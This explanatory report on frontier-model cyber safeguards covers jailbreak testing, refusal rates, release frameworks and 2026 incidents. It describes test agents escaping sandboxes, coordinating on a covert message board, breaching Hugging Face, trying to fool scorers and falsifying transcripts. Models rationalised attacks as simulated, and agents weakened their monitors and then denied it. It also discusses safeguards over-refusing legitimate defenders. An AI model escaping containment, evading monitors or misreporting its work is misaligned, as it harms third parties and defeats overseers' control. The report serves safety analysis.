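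### The layers and how testers probe them

Developers combine several safeguards because they expect each one to fail sometimes. Anthropic and OpenAI both use trained refusals, classifiers, account checks and detection of misuse after it happens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives another reason, which is that an attacker can split a harmful job into steps that each look acceptable and spread them over several sessions or accounts, so a check on one message may miss the pattern.

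Trained refusals are part of the model itself, so testers measure them by switching off the other safeguards and sending requests the model should decline, often in disguised form. They may use a fixed list of prompts, or have a second model converse with the first and change its approach after each refusal.

OpenAI runs classifiers alongside the model. A fast one checks whether a conversation concerns hacking or dangerous biology. If it does, a slower model identifies the type of risk and blocks the answer if the risk is too high. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors Astra's internal activity as it writes and can pause an answer for closer review. Testers run the system on conversations that experts have already judged, including borderline cases from real traffic, and count how many dangerous ones it flags.

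Account checks follow a user's behaviour over time. If someone repeatedly tries to build exploit chains, OpenAI can apply a stricter version of Astra's refusals, remove some abilities or ban the account. Later detection covers what the other layers missed. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks. Both layers are hard to test before release because they depend on what real users do over days or weeks. Most published results concern refusals and classifiers.

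Testers also attack the model and its safeguards together. For Astra, OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing, tried systematic variations on them and had automated attackers search for new ones. Its testers could often read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot see. One part of this work used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single A100 chip. The old jailbreaks and their variations produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench, the test built on past flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. But the automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them.

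Four private firms also tested Astra and were told which safeguard layer had stopped each attempt. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked forbidden help and left the model good enough at hacking to be useful. OpenAI used ExploitBench to check that hacking ability. The firms found no jailbreaks that met this standard. OpenAI's own testers, who had more access, had found some new ones, so the firms' result is weak evidence that none remained.

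### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of forbidden help, while a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request without being redesigned each time. Someone attacking the online shop from the earlier example might need to find a flaw, write an exploit, move to other machines and hide the traces. With a narrow jailbreak for writing exploits, the attacker would need another way to do the rest. A universal jailbreak could help with every step, and other attackers could reuse it on other targets.

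Developers concentrate on universal jailbreaks and accept that people will find some narrow ones. Anthropic does not think any developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a more modest aim of making universal jailbreaks very hard to produce and keeping the easier ones narrow.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a category of minor jailbreaks. The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests the safety margin. A wider margin makes it less likely that a harmful request will get through. A minor jailbreak gets only requests within the margin past the classifiers, so the user obtains help that was unlikely to be dangerous.

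Anthropic's classifiers should let the shop's programmer ask Fable 5 to fix the missing check on invoices. A request to look for other flaws that widely available models could also find is "low-risk dual use", a category in which the classifiers allow many requests but still block a large fraction. They should block a request for an exploit that proves the invoice flaw is real, even though security professionals write such exploits as part of their work. They should also block help with altering the shop's logs to conceal a theft, which Anthropic prohibits outright.

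### What the tests of Fable 5 found

In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on these safeguards. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams then attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, by Anthropic's account. An external bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*. The other testers had found none by launch either. The system card described breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", and Anthropic thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

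If testers find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, they still cannot rule out that people of their skill would find one about every 330 hours on average. At that rate, if it were steady, they would have a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. By the same calculation, 3,000 hours without success cannot rule out a rate of one per 1,000 hours. A thousand members of the public can put in 1,000 hours of attempts in a single hour. Few of them would be as skilled as the testers, but they would have no deadline.

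The US government learned of a bypass within three days of Fable 5's launch. Amazon researchers had used prompts that made the model identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government responded with an order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model until July.

Anthropic classed the bypass as minor. It reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Exploit development is on Anthropic's list of high-risk work, so the minor rating depends on this comparison with other models. Anthropic also said that researchers at the US government's testing center, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The pre-launch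 results concerned universal jailbreaks, so the bypass does not contradict them.

### What Astra's 91.5% measures

OpenAI published a single number for its equivalent problem. On its cyber jailbreak evaluations, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

The requests came from a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI ran them on Astra without the classifiers that protect the public version. Half the prompts came from an attacker that was not used to produce Astra's training data, which helps show whether Astra learned to resist jailbreaks in general or only those of the attackers it trained against.

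The comparison with Sol favours Astra, because the attackers designed the prompts to defeat older models. OpenAI says that the older models' low scores are expected and do not represent ordinary use. Prompts designed to defeat Astra might succeed more than 8.5% of the time. OpenAI also ran a test with attackers that adapt to the model's answers, and Astra again did better than its predecessors.

A model can also reach a high refusal rate by refusing legitimate requests. The small GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5% of the cyber prompts, while the larger GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI cautions that over-refusal may explain some of Luna's higher scores.

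#### Ten attempts

If each of an attacker's attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten in a row would all fail about 41% of the time (0.915¹⁰), so the attacker would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. At the ends of OpenAI's 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate, 88.4% and 94.4%, the attacker's chance of at least one success would be 71% and 44%, respectively. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the same calculation gives more than 99%.

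Real attempts are not independent. The 8.5% is an average over different prompts, some of which may work nearly every time and others never. If so, repeating a failed prompt, or trying a close variation, is less likely to work than the calculation implies. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better, and one who finds a working prompt can reuse it until the developer notices. OpenAI's test with adaptive attackers reflects this risk, since the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of ten attempts.

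The calculation also leaves out the other layers. Suppose a classifier stopped nine out of ten harmful answers that got past Astra's refusals. Each attempt would have a 0.85% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 8%. This assumes that the classifier and the model make unrelated mistakes, but a strangely worded prompt might get past both. For biology, OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers to reduce shared failures.

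Failed attempts can also lead OpenAI to restrict or ban the attacker's account. A single forbidden answer is rarely enough to carry out an attack. The 59% figure is best read as a reason not to rely on refusals alone.

### The cost to legitimate users

Stronger safeguards also block more legitimate work. OpenAI measured this by giving Astra defensive security tasks with its standard safeguards and again with Daybreak Blue, its access programme for vetted defenders. One type of task was writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised red teaming, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Astra can do most of this work, so the safeguards account for most of the difference.

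Those blocks are deliberate, because the safeguards can't verify whether an ordinary user who wants an exploit is a defender. Other blocks are false alarms triggered by harmless work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI had warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. This is partly because OpenAI also monitors Astra for unauthorised actions by the model itself.

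Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards activate in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. This figure includes requests that Anthropic wants to block, so it is not a false-alarm rate. It also covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model, as well as cybersecurity. Most people never ask about security, so the share is presumably much higher for those who work in it.

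Attackers are probably rare among users, so most blocks will affect other people. If one session in 10,000 involved an attacker and the safeguards activated in 5% of sessions, at most one activation in 500 would involve an attacker. When the safeguards activate, Fable 5 users at least get an answer from Opus 4.8. Many still complained that the safeguards were too broad. The classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging.

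Anthropic accepts false alarms partly because doing so lets it release a model sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company began with a very broad biology classifier and refined it after the launch. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

### Rating a jailbreak's severity

Anthropic and the US government reacted very differently to the Amazon report, and they had no common scale for comparing their judgements. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System provides such a scale for ordinary software flaws. Anthropic afterwards began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. OpenAI says it is also working with industry partners on a common rating.

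Anthropic's early draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or tasks it works on.
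- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise if, for instance, the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

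According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from weaker models, so it would presumably be rated CJS-0. Someone who doubted that comparison could use the same scale and assign a higher level. The draft lets the parties work from the same questions, but they could still disagree about how much an attacker gains.

The capability score also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak of Fable 5 would also receive a lower rating if a competitor released a model that found equally difficult flaws and had weaker safeguards.

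## What happens when a hacking test reaches real systems?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to, whereas a jailbreak needs a person who wants to misuse a model. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into real organisations during tests earlier in the year.

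### Why the tests are risky

Testers run capability evaluations on models that refuse fewer requests, without the classifiers and monitoring of a public release. In a hacking test, they also tell the model to break into something, and they repeat the test thousands of times. The main remaining barrier is the sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that runs the model's commands. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on this one barrier.

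Impossible tasks add to the danger. If an agent (a copy of a model working on its own in a harness) keeps trying after the permitted routes have failed, only forbidden ones are left. In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, some of whose tasks are probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack.

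### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The behaviour first appeared in training, two months before the attack. OpenAI was using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, on several research models it did not plan to release. On May 12, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. Later that month, agents used the service to reach the internet. The notes grew into a message board where agents exchanged files and discoveries, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

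OpenAI's staff saw parts of this but did not connect them. One team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed the package service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the message board, and started the ExploitGym tests on July 8. Agents had a new board running that evening.

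On July 9 an agent took control of an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. The next day another agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. By July 11 agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and over the following day they spread through several of its computer clusters. The agents took a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging. Some agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that four other services, all unnamed, were also affected.

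Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* describes several days of speculation about whose AI agent was responsible. OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. From July 13, they were also attacking OpenAI's network, and they gained full control of a research cluster there. On July 19, an alert about that activity started an investigation, which led OpenAI to the Hugging Face breach a day later.

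Safeguards on commercial AI models hampered Hugging Face's investigation of the attack because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The company instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse the attack and reconstructed about 17,600 events. Hugging Face found that the agents could have changed its private source code, but saw no sign that they had altered public models or datasets.

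### Claude on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents, and in September it added a fourth that the review had missed. All four occurred in exercises built by the contractor Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

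| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access, changed settings and viewed a person's private information | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and user data from a company with the same name as the fictional target, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
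| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Argued that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The details of the Opus 4.6 case come from Anthropic's October filing with the US financial regulator, which IBTimes UK summarises in *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two victims of the first three incidents, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

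Anthropic had previously reviewed only a sample of most test transcripts. The first three incidents involved six runs. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Spot checks can reveal a common fault in a test but will usually miss one this rare.

Meta and Google also had incidents in tests involving Irregular. One contractor's mistake can therefore affect several developers at once, and this is more likely because few firms can do this work.

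The AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that its researchers had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet with the cyber safeguards off. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. It found no escape from the sandbox and no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

### An open door and a broken lock

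In July, Anthropic stressed the difference between its incidents and OpenAI's. Claude went through a connection that the testers wrongly thought they had closed, and used basic techniques. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but its agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. A tester can prevent the first kind of failure by checking the configuration before each test. Preventing the second kind requires a sandbox that can withstand the ability being tested, and the tester does not yet know how strong that ability is.

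The distinction explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they attacked them. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which training does not make a model behave as its developer intends. The main evidence was that Claude kept writing in its reasoning that the systems were simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them.

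Several experiments changed the company's view. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript after editing the evidence it could see. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the preceding conversation, and those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

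Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue and had pursued the task recklessly. The internal model's decision to stop looks less reassuring because, when researchers reran that model from points in the transcript too, it continued the attack most of the time.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, accepted that the company was real but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented that incident, but probably not the one with Mythos 5.

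### What the agents were trying to achieve

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

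The agents were trying to get passing scores on tasks they could not solve. Within hours they worked out how to produce the secret text that proves success in ExploitGym. But they had read the published description of the test and predicted that the scorer would check how they obtained the text, so they looked for ways to fake a legitimate success or alter the records of what they had done. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because other people's test runs might be stored there.

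They had misunderstood their own test. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the stolen answers would already have passed. A sandbox failure like this also makes the score unreliable, because a high score could come from cheating rather than skill at writing exploits.

OpenAI describes the primary motive a little differently, as an attempt to cheat by looking up solutions. Testers can prevent that by keeping the answers somewhere else, but moving the answers doesn't stop agents from trying to deceive the scorer, which threatens any test that relies on automatic scoring. The outside investigators' version fits the evidence better, since many of the agents kept going after they had the answers.

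Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. One reasoned that "we should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents thought the work would help the group and were generally inclined to help one another. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents that discussed falsifying records wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

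#### The limits of the outside review

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on July 7 to 13. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's own cluster or the company's response, so they could not say where the behaviour came from or whether OpenAI should have stopped it sooner. OpenAI suspects that training agents to work in teams taught them to cooperate when they were supposed to work alone. It also found that training had rewarded some of the cheating. Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI has not shown that either factor caused the attack.

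The evidence has gaps. The investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which may leave out part of what drives a model's behaviour. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined.

METR took no payment, and the investigators had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from deletions they mention. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for more access too, wanting outsiders to be able to run the models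 involved and analyse their training data. Without that access, investigators can describe what a model did but can hardly test why. For its own incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR eight weeks of wide-ranging access to transcripts and staff, with an option to extend.

### What the developers changed

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it began its review. It resumed internal tests first and kept external tests of unreleased models on hold longer. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. After finding the fourth incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It found no further cases as serious as the four.

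The pause also temporarily halted the outside tests that provide a check on a developer's claims. To resume testing, outside organisations had to commit to new practices. By default, they must now run hacking tests without internet access and check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. They should have the model try to escape under supervision before the real test, and confirm that each task has a solution. They must list the allowed targets in the prompt and phrase limits as orders. If a connection is left open by mistake, the statement "you do not have internet access" becomes false and can mislead the model, while the order "You should not access the internet" still applies. A monitor must watch each run and end it if the model goes beyond the permitted targets.

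OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. Staff are supposed to pause the run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

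In September, an OpenAI research model in training reached the internet and questioned a public chatbot. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that the new system sent a top-priority alert less than twelve minutes after the chatbot's first answer, and a reviewer took it up three minutes later. But the model kept working for almost two and a half hours before someone stopped it. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for eleven days.

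OpenAI resumed frontier model training on October 1 without any connection to the live internet. Its models now practise on an "offline world", a large stored collection of web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company also set its strongest models to attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, reports that they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws in the virtual machines and added checks for secret communication. These changes make the new environment safer, but the results suggest that a stronger model may find more flaws.

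Complete physical separation would be more secure. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said it would require research teams to work at the data centres and doubted that the extra security would be worth it. OpenAI's researchers still control their experiments remotely.

### Does isolation make the tests less realistic?

A model in a sealed sandbox can't search the internet, download tools or look up a target's staff as a real attacker can, so its score may understate what it could do for such an attacker. OpenAI responds that models don't need the live internet for training or for most evaluations, and that they can practise searching and browsing on stored pages. Anthropic also makes isolation the default. Its August rules allow exceptions for outside tests that need a connection, if the company and the tester can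 reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted targets. Clubic reports that Anthropic cut internet access from all its internal evaluations in October.

This answer is convincing for most of the tests that developers use to measure hacking ability. A model that must exploit a known flaw in a browser engine needs the code and tools, which testers can supply offline. Simulated corporate networks don't need the internet either. Isolation is a greater limitation in tests of a whole attack on an unfamiliar organisation, because finding information is part of the task.

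The loss is greater when testers want to know how a model will behave. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave well on real systems, or they might justify harmful actions there with the same claim, as Mythos 5 did in the original incident.

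Making the simulation more convincing helps with this problem, but the more closely fictional companies resemble real ones, the harder it is for a model to distinguish them if the barrier fails. Anthropic suspects that training mostly in simulations may already have biased its models towards acting as if they are in one. A safer test environment therefore cannot replace training a model to stop when a target might be real.

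### What a model may do without a malicious user

Before these incidents, developers deciding whether to release a cyber-capable model mainly considered what it could do and whether safeguards would keep criminals from using it to hack. They now also have to consider what the model might do on its own while carrying out a legitimate request. ExploitGym scores and jailbreak rates do not measure this.

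Both companies argue that the public versions of their models are much safer in this respect than the tested versions. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model used ChatGPT's standard harness and instructions. Anthropic calculated that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. It also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

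These are the developers' own estimates, and one of Anthropic's other checks failed badly. A monitor that reads transcripts for reckless behaviour flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. Problems can also arise outside hacking tasks. In early October, according to Clubic, two OpenAI agents doing ordinary programming inside the company weakened the systems that monitored them, and one of them, running GPT-6 Astra, then denied it.

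This question can affect which version of a model a developer releases. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure instead of getting around an obstacle. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees also found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the practice tasks a mistake. It has also added a hacking exercise of a kind its pre-release tests had never included, with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether the setting is simulated or real.

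Restricting access does little to reduce this risk. Vetting can establish that a user is honest, but the users in these incidents were the developers and their testers. The organisations that Anthropic trusts with Mythos 5 also run it without the cyber safeguards that would have blocked the attacks. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing containment rules for those organisations.

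## How does a test result become a release decision?

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, the highest cyber rating in its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. It confirmed the rating on September 1 and released the model two days later. Under the framework, such a finding goes from the testers to an advisory group and then to the chief executive, and each has to make judgements that the scores alone cannot settle.

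### From the tester to the chief executive

OpenAI's testers start with automated tests. Each has an indicative threshold, a score the company sets in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a dangerous level. The testers try to draw out the model's full ability, but OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on that ability.

The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper examination, which may involve outside testers. It also considers how reliable the tests are, so a score does not automatically determine the rating.

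A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. After reading it, the group can recommend release, ask for more testing or propose different conditions, such as stronger safeguards or fewer users. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

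The framework does not say which staff write these reports, and this became a matter of dispute in August. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. Who writes the reports matters because the advisory group depends heavily on what the writers choose to test and how they describe the results.

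OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The company's leadership also appoints the advisory group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can decide without the group, which the framework says has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them, but the framework does not require leaders to wait for the board before a release. Employees cannot block a launch, but they can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report a suspected breach of the rules.

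### High and Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it can automate either "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Hardened targets are systems whose owners have closed off the easy ways in.

Critical also has two alternative criteria. A model meets the first if it finds unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and builds working exploits for them without human involvement. It meets the second if it devises and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

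A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because it could do great damage before any customer used it, for instance by breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

When OpenAI adopted these definitions in April 2025, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High threshold vague and pointed out that a model might help human hackers enormously before it automated their work. It said the Critical threshold sounded "extremely high", and less than a year and a half later OpenAI judged that Astra had reached that threshold.

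The objection about vagueness also applies to Critical, since the definition doesn't say how many systems count as "many". For Astra, OpenAI described expert tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, along with benchmark results. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but another company with the same evidence could have required more systems before rating the model Critical.

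OpenAI's framework is much less specific about what should happen next. It requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, but the framework's appendix describes safeguards only for High models. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical.

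On August 18, while Astra's rating was still provisional, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the existing document dated from 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the start of December 2026, and it rated and released Astra under the old one.

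In the meantime, OpenAI set requirements for Astra through announcements. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and from August 7 it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Whether this satisfied the rule to halt development depends on whether those announcements count as specifying a Critical standard. OpenAI judged that itself, and outsiders had no earlier written standard to check the safeguards against.

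### Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8, 2026, sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one possible sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions, and one the automation of research. None concerns hacking by criminals or hostile states.

Anthropic's regular risk reports follow the same structure. A commentary on one of them, *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026), notes that hacking had no chapter or formal rating of its own, yet led to more of the changes in the document than any other subject. It came up under misalignment, monitoring and protecting the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

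Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to tie release more closely to safeguards. Under the May 2025 version, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. Version 3, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers do not. The company argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The blogger thezvi replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy rests on flexibility and that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

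Anthropic's experts draft a risk report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then approve it and decide how it affects releases. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve a report only when the case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already create.

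The policy therefore does not seem to have required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April. If Anthropic publicly released a significantly more capable model, the policy required it to publish a discussion of how the model changed its risk assessment. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was very low, though higher than for earlier models. It separately decided to keep the model from the public because of its hacking ability. The essay *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accuses the company of breaking the policy, but the alleged breach concerns publication of the discussion, not who got access to the model.

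Anthropic could therefore hold back Mythos Preview without pointing to a threshold, and it could release a similar model without showing that it had met a cyber standard set in advance.

| Level | Trigger | Required safeguards | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Protection against misuse before release; security controls during development; protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Chief executive or delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse |
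| OpenAI, Critical | Zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets | Sufficient safeguards during development as well; a halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | The same |
| Anthropic | None for hacking | None specific to hacking; a published risk discussion for a significantly more capable public model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust approval only when marginal risk is central to the case |

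### One model under several frameworks

The other large developers define the danger in still other ways. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the cyber thresholds that the industry body's members had in mid-February. It still includes an entry for Anthropic, which put version 3 of its framework into effect eleven days later.

Most members use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. The Forum considers these easier to measure than risk and a better guide to danger than the computing power used in training. Meta's thresholds instead describe outcomes, such as the takeover of a company's network. The Forum found broad agreement on two dangers: models that help unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that can carry out a whole attack alone. It found no agreed meaning for words such as "significant",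 and little agreement on what counts as a well-protected system.

Suppose a model can find unknown flaws in a fully patched browser and turn them into working exploits without help, but fails every time on a simulated company network with patched software and two-step logins. The table applies the members' thresholds to this model, using Anthropic's current policy.

| Threshold | What it covers | Has the model crossed it? |
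|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, or automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Yes, by the first route |
| OpenAI, Critical | Zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | Depends on an estimate of harm |
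| Meta, Cyber 1 | Automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network | No |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them | Probably |
| Amazon | Help beyond public tools that lets a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Probably |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | Not applicable |

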